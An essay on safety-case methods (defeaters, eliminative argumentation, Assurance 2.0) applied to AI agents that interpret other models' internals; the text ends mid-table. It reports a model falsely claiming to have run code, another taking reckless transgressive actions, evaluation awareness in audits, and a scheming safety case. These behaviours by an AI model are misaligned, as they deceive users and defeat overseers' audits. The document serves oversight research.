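# Defeaters and confidence arguments for safety-case steps performed by AI interpreters

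## Assurance cases and the steps an AI interpreter performs

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When that property is safety, the argument is called a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Other fields have since adopted them, including the automotive industry, health care and high-rise building safety. From 2024, the idea spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build such models, include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda.

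Feakins and colleagues, writing from a safety engineering background, think AI safety cases have kept the name but dropped much of the practice. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its makers made throughout development, whereas AI developers tend to test a finished model and infer that it is safe because they found no problems. They also object to a published example of an AI safety case that places evidence directly beneath a claim, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

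Developers now use AI systems to examine the internals of other AI systems and report what they find. If a safety claim depends on such a report, the AI system that wrote it has made one of the inferences in the safety case. The problem is then to find the doubts that could defeat that inference and to decide how much the remaining doubts should lower confidence in the claim.

### Claims, steps and sideclaims

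*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into a claim, the evidence, and a structured argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The argument consists of steps, each of which justifies one claim from evidence, from lower-level subclaims, or from both. The steps usually form a tree, with evidence at the leaves and the top claim, such as "this system is acceptably safe", at the root.

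In one of Rushby's examples, an engineer argues that an aircraft component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. This step is sound only if the aircraft has no other mode of operation. Such a condition is called a sideclaim. The engineer writes it down beside the step, and it needs evidence of its own.

Rushby's view of how strict a step should be has changed. In 2015 he expected most steps to be inductive, meaning that the subclaims strongly support the claim above them without guaranteeing it. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) asked for deductive steps wherever possible, so that the claim must be true if its subclaims are. They use sideclaims to make steps deductive. Where nobody yet knows what condition is missing, they suggest adding a placeholder sideclaim that amounts to "something missing here" and leaving it without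 evidence as a reminder of the gap.

Deduction is not enough at the leaves of an assurance case, where claims rest directly on evidence. Test results do not logically entail that a component works, so somebody has to look at them and decide. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the argument at this point documents a *human* assessment that the evidence persuasively attests the claim. An AI interpreter takes over all or a large part of this assessment.

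Since certainty is out of reach, they require the justification in a finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Residual doubts may stay in the case if its developers have examined and deliberately accepted them. A case fails this standard if it contains a doubt that nobody noticed, or one that somebody noticed but ignored.

### Three kinds of defeater

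A defeater is a reason to doubt something in the case. The American philosopher John Pollock developed the basic distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters in the 1970s and 1980s, as part of a theory of how beliefs gain and lose their justification. Suppose an object looks red to you, and you conclude that it is red. If a reliable witness who has handled the object tells you it is white, you have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion false. If you instead notice a red lamp shining on the object, you have an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the object's appearance shows its colour. The lamp is no reason to think the object has some other colour, because red things also look red under a red lamp.

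Assurance work needs a third term, because evidence can itself be bad. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a test oracle, the means by which engineers judge whether a test came out right. The claim is that the oracle is sound, and the evidence is that engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. Three different discoveries could hurt this step. Someone catches the oracle passing a wrong output, which rebuts the claim. Someone finds that the validation records are corrupt, which undermines the evidence. Or someone points out that the requirements changed between the two versions. The records are then accurate and the oracle may be fine, but a good performance on the old requirements is no guide to the new ones, and the inference is undercut. (Bloomfield and Rushby themselves use only two categories, and count evidence that is merely too thin as a case of undercutting.)

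The kind of defeater determines what the assessor should believe afterwards. A rebutting defeater should make the assessor think the claim is more likely to be false. An undermining or undercutting defeater removes the support the evidence gave, so the assessor's confidence should return to roughly what it was before they saw that evidence. Many doubts about AI interpreters have this second effect. If an interpreter misdescribes part of a model, the assessor loses a reason to think the model is safe without learning that it is dangerous.

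### What an AI interpreter works with

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces the next token, a word or piece of a word. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model must represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations, and treat each one as a single unit of meaning.

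A feature starts as a set of numbers with no name. A person or a language model labels it with a short description, usually after looking at the passages of text on which the feature is most active and the outputs it promotes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses labels such as "in an acronym" and "say DAG". Its largest sets contain 30 million features, too many for people to label by hand. A label is a hypothesis about what a feature does, so it can be wrong.

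A transcoder extracts features of this sort. It is a separate network trained to imitate the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the component in each layer of the model that processes one position in the text at a time. The transcoder reads the activations x and computes feature activations a = JumpReLU(W_enc · x), where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. A second matrix, W_dec, turns the active features into an estimate ŷ of the MLP's true output y. Training minimises the squared error ‖ŷ − y‖² plus a penalty for having many features active at once, so only about a hundred are active at each position. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

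Replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders and leaving the rest unchanged produces a replacement model. The best one for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, researchers build a *local* replacement model, which adds the transcoders' errors back in and freezes the attention patterns (the weights that determine which earlier positions the model draws on). By construction, its outputs on that prompt match the original's exactly, but the two models could still reach those outputs by different internal steps. Mechanistic faithfulness means using the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues test for it by disturbing both models in the same way and comparing how they respond.

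An attribution graph is a diagram of how the local replacement model processes one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the transcoders' errors and the candidate outputs. The weight of the edge from a source s to a target t is the activation of s multiplied by the strength of the connection, A = a_s · w_(s→t), and the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input. Given the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group" followed by "(N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for saying each first letter to a "say DAG" feature. Researchers usually prune nine nodes in ten, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth, and hundreds of nodes may still remain. The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one position to another, which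 may be why "National" hardly appears in this one.

An interpreting agent is a language model with tools for reading another model's internals. It decides where to look, reads what the tools return and writes up its findings. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts automated interpretability as one of six research orientations. Some agents use tools other than transcoders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an agent that uses a natural language autoencoder, a network that takes the activation at one token and returns a sentence explaining it. That sentence serves as both the feature and its label.

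### Three roles for an AI in a case

An AI system can enter an assurance case by producing data, by drawing an inference from data, or by judging the argument as a whole. Anthropic's documents of 2026 contain all three. In the automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, investigator models produced data by running about 4,100 investigations, most of them containing many conversations. The agent with the autoencoder inferred from activations what the model was representing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment.

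These roles overlap somewhat. A model that scores an audit transcript for dishonesty, for example, is already interpreting it. But the roles need different checks. Engineers can rerun a test that produced suspect data, and they can compare an AI's review of an argument with a human's. An inference about a model's internals is harder to check because there is often no independent record of what the activations meant. Here, a "machine-performed step" means a step in which the AI draws that kind of inference.

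### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such work. Its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview had sections on measuring unstated evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) and on inhibiting the internal representations behind it. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

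The September card for Mythos 5.1 describes an investigation divided between Claude and human reviewers. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning, most of them from an early snapshot of the model. It looked for places where the autoencoder's readouts differed from what the model had said or went beyond what it had done. Claude then clustered the findings into patterns, and humans reviewed the clusters. In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent for a browser game and told the user that the second version won decisively "in my runs", although it had no means of running code. The readouts at those tokens described the passage as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

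That finding is easy to believe, because the transcript alone proves that no run took place. Other findings lack such support. In one pattern, the model reasoned at length about a harmful action while the readouts suggested that it had already decided to take it, which nothing in the visible text could confirm. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. All the activations in the analysis came from the early snapshot, so relying on this conclusion for the released model would require a sideclaim that the two are alike in the relevant respects. The oracle example had the same gap, because its evidence concerned a previous version.

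By November, headline figures relied on AI-made readings of model internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level on 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a reader cannot tell from the share of transcripts whether the model would have acted worse, better or much the same without the awareness.

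AI interpreters plainly inform safety assessments, but it is less clear whether any published safety case rests on a step they performed. The argument about misalignment in the August risk report is structured like an assurance case, with eight numbered claims, some of them divided into subclaims. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, serves as a sideclaim for the rest. Claim 3.4 is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment, and Anthropic reports its AI-made interpretability findings in alignment assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 in turn relies on the risk report for its judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. An AI interpreter's inference could therefore affect a published safety claim. However, Anthropic's wording of the eight claims does not name an AI interpreter's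 finding as the ground for any of them, or show how much weight such findings carried in the judgement behind claim 3.4.

### The running example

An invented case makes the structure easier to see. A developer wants to deploy a coding model, M, that did well in an audit. If M did well only because it represented the audit tasks as tests, the result is a poor guide to what M will do for customers. The developer therefore sets an interpreting agent to work. The agent builds attribution graphs for M's answers on the audited tasks, searches them for features whose labels mention tests or evaluation, and traces whether any of these features influenced the answers. It reports that none did. The developer enters a claim in the safety case: *M's answers on audited coding tasks do not depend on whether M represents the task as a test.*

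The claim rests on three links and a sideclaim:

- Label link: every feature in M that represents "this is a test" has a label that says so.
- Model link: the attribution graphs show the influences that exist in M.
- Agent link: the agent searched adequately and reported correctly what it found.
- Scope sideclaim: the audited tasks resemble the tasks M will meet in deployment.

The scope sideclaim connects the claim to safety. Without it the developer has learned something about the audit and nothing about customers.

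Because the claim is negative, the links must meet a higher standard than they would for a positive finding. One correct label and one real path would be enough to show that a test feature influenced an answer, but the agent can show that none did only if the labels missed no test feature and the graphs missed no path, including any through the attention patterns that the graphs leave out.

All three kinds of defeater can apply to this argument. If an engineer removes the cues that mark a task as a test and M's answers change, that result rebuts the claim, whatever the agent reported. If the logs show that the agent's report cites graphs it never built, that undermines the evidence. If the agent turns out to have passed over a feature that represents tests because it was labeled "numbered instructions", that undercuts the inference through the label link. M's answers may still be independent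 of the feature, but the developer no longer has grounds for saying so.

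## Eliminative argumentation and the counting of doubts

People who write a safety case usually believe that the system is safe before they begin. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, investigators found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) use the crash in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* to show how confirmation bias can affect a safety case. In eliminative argumentation, a method for countering this bias, the people writing a case list every reason they can find to doubt it and then try to remove those reasons one by one.

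John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed eliminative argumentation at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute between 2012 and 2015. They took the idea from Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that a hypothesis gains support as investigators rule out the ways it could be false. On this view, a successful test adds confidence only if someone can name a doubt that it removes.

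### The method, worked on a keypad

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, demonstrate the method on a medical device whose users type in its settings. The claim is that the keypad markings are unambiguous. They first look for rebutting defeaters, which are findings that would show the claim to be false, and give two. Experts who review the design could find an ambiguous marking, or the logs could contain typing errors that ambiguous markings caused.

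The analyst then presents evidence against each doubt. A design review found no ambiguities, and the logs contain no user errors. The analyst also has to write out the inference rule that connects each piece of evidence to the claim, such as "if a review finds no ambiguities, the markings are unambiguous". Most assurance cases leave these rules unstated, which makes the rules hard to challenge.

The analyst then attacks both the evidence and the rules. The review is useless as evidence if the experts looked at an old version of the design, and its rule fails if the review process was deficient. The logs could be inaccurate, and their rule fails if there were too few trials, atypical users, or atypical conditions of use. That makes six specific doubts in place of the original two.

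Goodenough and colleagues treat four of the six doubts as removed. To address the doubt that the review may have been deficient, for example, they add a claim that the reviewers followed accepted practice, and they see no reason to question that claim further. The other two doubts, about atypical users and atypical conditions, stay open and are marked that way in the diagram of the argument, which they call a confidence map.

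Anyone could go on raising doubts for ever, and Goodenough and colleagues admit that this disturbs most people new to the method. They stop when a point seems so obvious that more argument would not increase anyone's confidence. They offer no test for whether this judgement is right, but reviewers can see on the map where the analyst made it.

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) describes two ways to respond when a doubt turns out to be well founded. If a system fails at low temperatures, for instance, its developers can repair it or narrow the claim to temperatures above freezing. Goodenough's 2015 slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, add that developers can show that the reported failure was not really a failure, or accept the failure and the lower confidence that results, if necessary by reopening a doubt they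 had marked as removed.

### The label link

The same slides contain an example close to the work of an AI interpreter. A static analysis tool, which looks for errors in code without running it, reports that it found none. Goodenough lists four ways that report could be wrong: the tool cannot detect some errors, someone used it incorrectly, it did not analyze some of the code, or reviewers dismissed a warning about a real error. Separately, the code could contain errors of a kind no static analysis can detect, such as a mistake in the specification. That doubt undercuts the inference even if the report is correct.

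In the running example, the label link is the claim that every feature in M that represents "this is a test" has a label that says so. Suppose the developer has two pieces of evidence for it. Engineers wrote pairs of prompts, each pair containing the same coding task with and without a sign that it was a test. They listed the features that were active only when the sign was present, and a reader confirmed that the label of every feature on the list mentioned tests. In addition, a second language model used the labels alone to predict where each feature would be active, and its predictions were mostly right. Five doubts about this evidence might look like this:

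| Doubt | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The activations came from an earlier snapshot of M | Undermining | Removed: the logs record the version |
| The reader approved a label that does not mention tests | Undermining | Removed: a second reader checked the list |
| The prompt pairs used too few kinds of sign | Undercutting | Open |
| The second model made its predictions on the passages from which the labels were written | Undermining | Removed: the engineers used new passages |
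| A label can predict well and still name the wrong thing | Undercutting | Open |

The last doubt is that a test feature could be mislabeled "numbered instructions". If most test tasks in the sample arrive as numbered instructions, that label will predict the feature's activity very well. The developer can address the doubt by trying numbered instructions unrelated to tests, and tests without numbered instructions. If the feature is active on the tests but not on the unrelated instructions, the label is wrong and the label link is false as stated, although this only undercuts the inference to the claim above it.

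Without the table, the developer could truthfully report that the labels passed two checks. The table shows that neither check addresses the mistake that matters most here.

### Counting the doubts

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence in a claim as i|n, read "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts identified and i is the number removed. They call this a Baconian probability. The keypad claim scores 4|6 because they count only the most specific doubts, leaving out the two general ones that these replaced. The label link scores 3|5.

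A score of 2|4 leaves two doubts open, while 1|2 leaves only one, so the scores are not equivalent as fractions would be. A score of 0|n means that nobody has yet removed any reason for doubting the claim, though the claim may still be true. A score of n|n means that no *identified* doubt remains.

They preferred this count to an ordinary probability because they wanted a measure that shows why evidence should increase confidence. In the 2012 report they imagine a program with four blocks of code and consider only errors that make a block fail every time it runs. If each block has one chance in a thousand of containing such an error, the probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996, before testing. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this probability only to 0.999, but raises the count from 0|4 to 3|4.

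The comparison makes probability look slightly less useful than it is. The probability of an error fell from about 0.004 to 0.001, so the test removed three quarters of the doubt on either measure. But counting doubts doesn't require knowing the one-in-a-thousand figure, which nobody would know for a claim about a new AI model.

The complete score for the program is lower, at 4|8. The test result is open to three doubts: the method of judging success could be wrong, the test could have used a different version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran could be inaccurate. The example removes none of these. It does remove a further doubt, about the inference rule, because the rule is true by definition.

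### What is wrong with the count

Goodenough and colleagues point out that the score depends on how the analyst divides up the problem. The four-block program has two possible paths, and the test covers one of them. The same evidence therefore gives 1|2 if the analyst argues by paths and 3|4 if the analyst argues by blocks. They conclude that nobody should compare such scores directly.

Counting also gives every doubt the same weight. Graydon's *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016) considers two doubts about a software test report. One is that the testers used the wrong version of the software. The other is that random bit flips in memory corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Removing only one of them gives 1|2 in either case, although any engineer would much rather remove the first.

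Graydon, who wrote the paper at NASA, traces this trouble to a change in what the notation means. Goodenough and colleagues took i|n from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it as a rank. Cohen arranged the tests for a type of hypothesis in order of importance and made each test include all the earlier ones, so a hypothesis that reached level 4 had better support than one that stopped at level 3. Without that ordering, a higher score can go with weaker support. Cohen rejected simply counting the tests passed, partly because some tests are much better than others at exposing a false hypothesis.

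Graydon reports that Goodenough and colleagues accepted that defeaters differ in importance but did not think weights were essential. They replied that a sensible developer would not pad a case with trivial doubts any more than with absurdly unlikely hazards. But the problem arises even without padding, because two honest analysts can divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts. Graydon allows that the count might still be useful if most defeaters in practice are about equally important, but found no study that had tested this.

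Counting doubts also gives a team that wants a good score a reason to stop looking for them. Suppose the keypad team spends another week searching and finds three doubts that it cannot yet remove. Its score changes from 4|6 to 4|9. The keypad has not changed and the team understands it better, but the case now looks worse than a rival's that nobody examined as closely.

Goodenough and colleagues partly answer this by ignoring n and looking at the doubts that remain. This works when the extra search turns up doubts that the team can remove, because the number left open does not change. It fails in the keypad team's case, where the open doubts rise from two to five. An assessor can tell whether those five doubts are serious by reading the list, but not from the count alone.

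The later version of the method largely abandons counting doubts. Diemert and colleagues, who include Goodenough and Weinstock, have the analyst include a confidence level in each inference rule: unknown, low, moderate or high. Their example is the doubt that a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it does not, and adding a formal proof gives high confidence. If the proof is not yet available, the case records this, and readers can see what the proof would add.

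In a larger example from air traffic control, two aircraft might use the same identifying code. Part of the evidence that the software detects this comes from simulations, and one doubt is whether they covered enough situations. Confidence that this doubt is resolved is low when the simulation scripts are based on real operations but their coverage has not been analyzed. Under the rules, this low confidence limits confidence in the higher-level claims, so the case cannot reach high confidence that it has dealt with duplicate codes from incoming aircraft.

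The levels avoid wrongly treating all doubts as equal, because the analyst has to judge how much each combination of evidence is worth. However, they depend on that judgement at every step. Diemert and colleagues ask analysts to justify each level, and leave a formal method for combining the levels to future work.

### Does removing a doubt raise confidence or restore it?

Goodenough and colleagues hold that confidence in a claim grows as doubts about it are eliminated. A critic could reply that refuting an objection only restores the confidence the claim had before anyone objected. Either view can be right, depending on what the assessor believed beforehand.

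The last doubt in the table is that a label can predict well and still name the wrong thing. An assessor might think there is a 20% chance that this problem affects M's labels. She would be 95% confident in the label link without the problem and 40% confident with it, so her confidence now is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%. Her confidence would rise to 95% if an experiment refuted the doubt, and to about 92% if the experiment only cut the chance of the problem to 5%.

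A second assessor has never thought of this doubt and already says 95%. When he learns of the doubt and its refutation together, he stays at 95%. He now has a better reason for that number, because if a colleague had mentioned only the doubt a day earlier, he should have dropped to 84%.

So removing a doubt raises confidence only if the assessor had already allowed for it. Even then, confidence cannot rise above the level the assessor would have had if the doubt had been unfounded all along. It can pass that limit only indirectly, when a capable team searches hard and every doubt it finds turns out to be baseless. The assessor may then reasonably think it less likely that serious doubts remain undiscovered, and the possibility of such doubts was part of the reason confidence was only 95%.

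Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, distinguishes three ways of treating defeaters. On the eliminative interpretation, resolving a defeater gives the claim extra credit. On the deductive interpretation, resolving it can at most restore what the defeater took away. On the strict interpretation, a claim is fully defeated while any defeater against it remains unresolved. Diemert thinks some practitioners may want the strict interpretation where a failure would be catastrophic.

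The arithmetic above favours the deductive interpretation for undercutting and undermining defeaters. Diemert points out that, under the eliminative interpretation, a claim can reach maximum belief without any direct support, because its authors resolved every objection they had thought of. That is legitimate only if the objections cover every way the claim could be false. (Assurance 2.0 allows this kind of argument through an "exact defeater", which states the negation of the claim.) The four-block program meets this condition, because any error must be in one of the four blocks. The label link does not, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a label can be wrong. The developer therefore needs positive evidence that the labels are right as well as answers to the objections.

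### Experience of use

The most concrete report of the method in use is *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), from BlackBerry QNX, whose operating system is certified for use in safety-critical products such as cars. Between 2010 and 2016, QNX prepared six assurance cases for the operating system, each in two different notations, and all of them satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, its engineers used eliminative argumentation and found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. They could fix some at once, but for others QNX had to send the certification body thirteen formal requests for permission to correct a problem over time.

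One problem concerned static analysis. Programmers at QNX had to publish the results whenever they submitted a code change for review. In earlier years, the safety engineers had asked whether programmers followed this rule, and the programmers and a sample of the records indicated that they did. This time the engineers asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when programmers had *not* followed it. Some programmers said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, the new version did not always come with new results. This had bothered them for a while but had never seemed serious enough to report.

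Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found all the problems he describes, though they had not. There was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from the engineers taking a fresh look at a familiar product. But six earlier attempts had failed to find these problems, so it is plausible that the reversed question produced much of the gain. QNX got this benefit from an approach that Hobbs calls "still not quantitative", and he was looking into whether quantifying it would be practical.

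Diemert interviewed 19 people who prepare assurance cases and found that raising defeaters was their most common way of gaining confidence in a case after peer review, while many distrusted numerical methods. They also complained that they had no guidance on when to stop looking for defeaters. Diemert recruited the participants through professional networks and had helped develop the method, so the interviews may overstate its popularity.

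QNX's success depended on programmers who knew about the problem but had never had occasion to mention it. When an AI interpreter labels millions of features, there may be no such person, because nobody watched it work. The developer can ask the interpreter the reversed question, but somebody then has to check that answer too.

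## Recording doubts in Assurance 2.0 and in separate confidence arguments

The table of doubts about M's labels lists what could be wrong with one claim, but doesn't show which other claims depend on it. Two published designs attach each doubt to the part of the argument it threatens. Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, records doubts in the same diagram as the safety argument. A design from 2011 puts the reasons for trusting the safety argument in a second argument beside it.

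### Six blocks and a strict rule

Assurance 2.0 allows only a few standard shapes for an argument step, called blocks, whereas most assurance cases let the writer choose any shape. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the first five blocks below, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) adds the sixth.

- *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise. "The light is OK" might become "the light works now and will go on working for a stated time".
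- *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as a design and the program that implements it.
- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, for example one for each hazard.
- *Calculation* works out a property of the whole from properties of its parts.
- *Evidence incorporation* connects a piece of evidence to a claim that describes it.
- *Exact defeater* supports a claim by refuting its negation.

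The reasoning steps above the evidence have to be deductive. In symbols, where ∧ means "and" and ⊃ means "implies", each one has the form

(sideclaim ∧ subclaims) ⊃ parent claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby are this strict because, if the subclaims only suggest the parent claim, either the reasoning is wrong or something is missing, and the missing piece could be a safety flaw.

Philosophers call this style of argument "natural language deductivism", a term that began as an insult. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt it "with pride", but they don't claim the certainty of a mathematical proof. The premises are only reasonable or plausible, so the conclusion is too. Making a step deductive therefore moves the uncertainty into the sideclaim, where a reader can find it, but doesn't remove any.

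An argument is *valid* if every claim rests on a block below it, down to evidence, stated assumptions or accepted residual doubts. Software can check validity. A valid argument is *sound* if people judge that each step's written justification is good. That judgement must also be indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt could overturn it.

Indefeasibility also gives developers a rule for when they may stop, whereas eliminative argumentation left them to rely on their own sense of what was obvious. The rule is demanding, but somebody still has to judge which doubts are credible. Even an indefeasible claim can deserve less than full confidence, for instance when it rests on a hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect.

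### Logic before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby assess a case in layers. They examine its logic, challenge it with defeaters, and then estimate their confidence in it numerically. Elsewhere in the 2025 report they put the defeaters before the logic, but the numerical estimate still comes last. The order of the first two layers matters little, because a step counts as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it, and in practice people do both together.

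Assurance 2.0 gives numerical confidence a smaller role than logical assessment, partly because a number can hide a failure. If a claim rests on twenty subclaims and one is hopeless, the average will barely change, whereas the logical assessment leaves the claim unsupported. Developers use the numbers to compare arguments, find where a case is thin, and decide how much evidence they can omit for a less dangerous system.

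In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a published AI safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share). Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument and found faults including missing sideclaims and unresolved defeaters.

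One of DeepMind's premises was that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers countered with the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any concealment. They did not go on to estimate confidence, because the case still had open defeaters. The exercise shows that Assurance 2.0 can be used on an AI safety case, but it is not an independent test of the method because Bloomfield was one of the reviewers.

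### What a defeater does to a claim

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. Anyone with a doubt adds a red node to the diagram, pointing to the doubted claim, step or evidence. The wording can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The doubted claim immediately becomes unsupported. So does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim, because a parent claim needs all its subclaims and its sideclaim to be true.

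The developers then have to investigate by building a subcase, a small argument with its own evidence, under the defeater. The result determines what happens next.

| Value of the defeater's own claim | Effect on the claim it targets | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported: nobody has finished investigating | Unsupported | Complete the subcase |
| True: the doubt was justified | Unsupported | Repair the argument or the system, or accept a residual doubt if the risk is small enough |
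| False: the doubt was a false alarm | None | Keep the defeater as a comment for later readers |

A justified doubt makes its target unsupported rather than false, because undercutting and undermining defeaters only remove the reasons for a claim. Similarly, a false subclaim doesn't make its parent false. If handling three hazards would make a system safe, failing to handle one of them doesn't prove that the system is unsafe, because that hazard might never arise. Concluding that the system is unsafe would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

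The rules are less informative about rebutting defeaters. If an engineer removes the signs of a test and M's answers change, an ordinary defeater recording this result makes the claim unsupported, as would a defeater recording a flaw in the agent's search. A reader has to open the defeater to learn that the developer has evidence against the claim and has not just lost the evidence for it.

Residual doubts can make a safety case look stronger than it is. Developers must justify accepting such a doubt, and Bloomfield and Rushby sort these doubts by severity. But the calculation treats an accepted doubt as false, as if someone had refuted it. The top claim can then come out true while real doubts remain, so a reader needs the list of accepted doubts as well as the verdict.

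Defeaters can themselves have defeaters. In one example from the 2024 report, an electrician has installed a light, and the argument that it is OK covers the bulb, the switch and the wiring, with a sideclaim that nothing else needs considering. Someone objects that each part might work now but fail soon. The electrician answers the objection about the bulb by showing that it is an LED with a long life. Nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so the objection stands, and both the sideclaim and the claim that the light is OK are unsupported. The right response is to add future failure to the main argument.

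The report is slightly inconsistent about what such an answer does. In their introduction, Bloomfield and colleagues write that a well-supported second defeater refutes the one it attacks. Under their detailed rules, an ordinary second defeater only makes the first one unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks its target. The detailed rules are the better guide. Suppose an engineer suspects that the feature labeled "numbered instructions" actually represents tests, because it was active on most of the test tasks. A colleague replies that all those tasks arrived as numbered instructions. The reply undermines the engineer's evidence, but the suspicion could still be right. The label remains in doubt until somebody shows that the feature does not represent tests.

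### Exact defeaters

An exact defeater's claim is the precise negation of the claim it points to, so whatever makes one of them true makes the other false. If the exact defeater is unsupported, its target is too. The tool that Bloomfield and colleagues use cannot detect whether two ordinary English sentences negate each other, so the user has to declare that a defeater is exact. The tool then ignores any argument already under the target until the user removes the exact defeater.

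In the example about the light, the claim that the bulb has a long life is an exact defeater of the claim that it will soon wear out. For the suspicious feature, the colleague could use the claim "this feature does not represent tests" if the experiment separating tests from numbered instructions supports it.

Exact defeaters also let a developer write an eliminative argument in Assurance 2.0. The developer states that the system is safe, attaches the exact defeater "the system is unsafe", and lists under it every reason it might be true. Any one of these reasons would make the system unsafe, so the developer has to refute them all to show that the defeater is false and the system is therefore safe.

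Read literally, the 2024 rules do not let this argument reach its conclusion. A decomposition can make the claim above it true or unsupported, but never false, so refuting every listed reason leaves "the system is unsafe" only unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues allow that falsehood could properly pass upward where the subclaims are equivalent to the parent claim. In an eliminative argument, this requires a complete list of reasons. Their software does not try to judge this, and in May 2024 it did not yet handle refutation at all.

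The gap is therefore more than a technicality for the label link, which has no such complete list.

### What was measured and what would be useful

Assurance 2.0 brings in evidence in two steps. The lower step supports a *measured claim*, which states what the evidence is. The upper step goes from that claim to a *useful claim*, which states what the evidence means for the system. For example, the measured claim might be that the tests exercised a specified share of the program's structure, and the useful claim might be that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that should never run but might after a fault.

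Bloomfield and Rushby use a story from the Second World War to illustrate the danger of merging the two. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to put armour on its planes. Records of damaged planes that had returned showed 1.73 bullet holes per square foot on the fuselage and only 1.11 on the engines. This seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but it actually showed that a plane could survive heavy damage there. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where the holes were missing, because planes hit there had not come back.

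Barrett and colleagues found a similar gap when they reviewed DeepMind's case. They judged that the evidence moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They thought it only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked such stealth in deployment, and the safety argument depended on that second claim.

When software checks an Assurance 2.0 case for validity, it counts a measured claim as true if its evidence is present. People have to judge how well that claim supports the one above it. This is a sensible division of labour for an AI interpreter, provided the measured claim is worded modestly. For example, "The agent reported that no test feature influenced M's answers" is true if the report contains that statement, but attaching the report doesn't establish the claim about M itself.

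### The running example in Assurance 2.0

The developer's argument about M is now a short chain. Each row of the table follows from the row above only if its sideclaim is true.

| Claim | Sideclaim needed to reach it |
|---|---|
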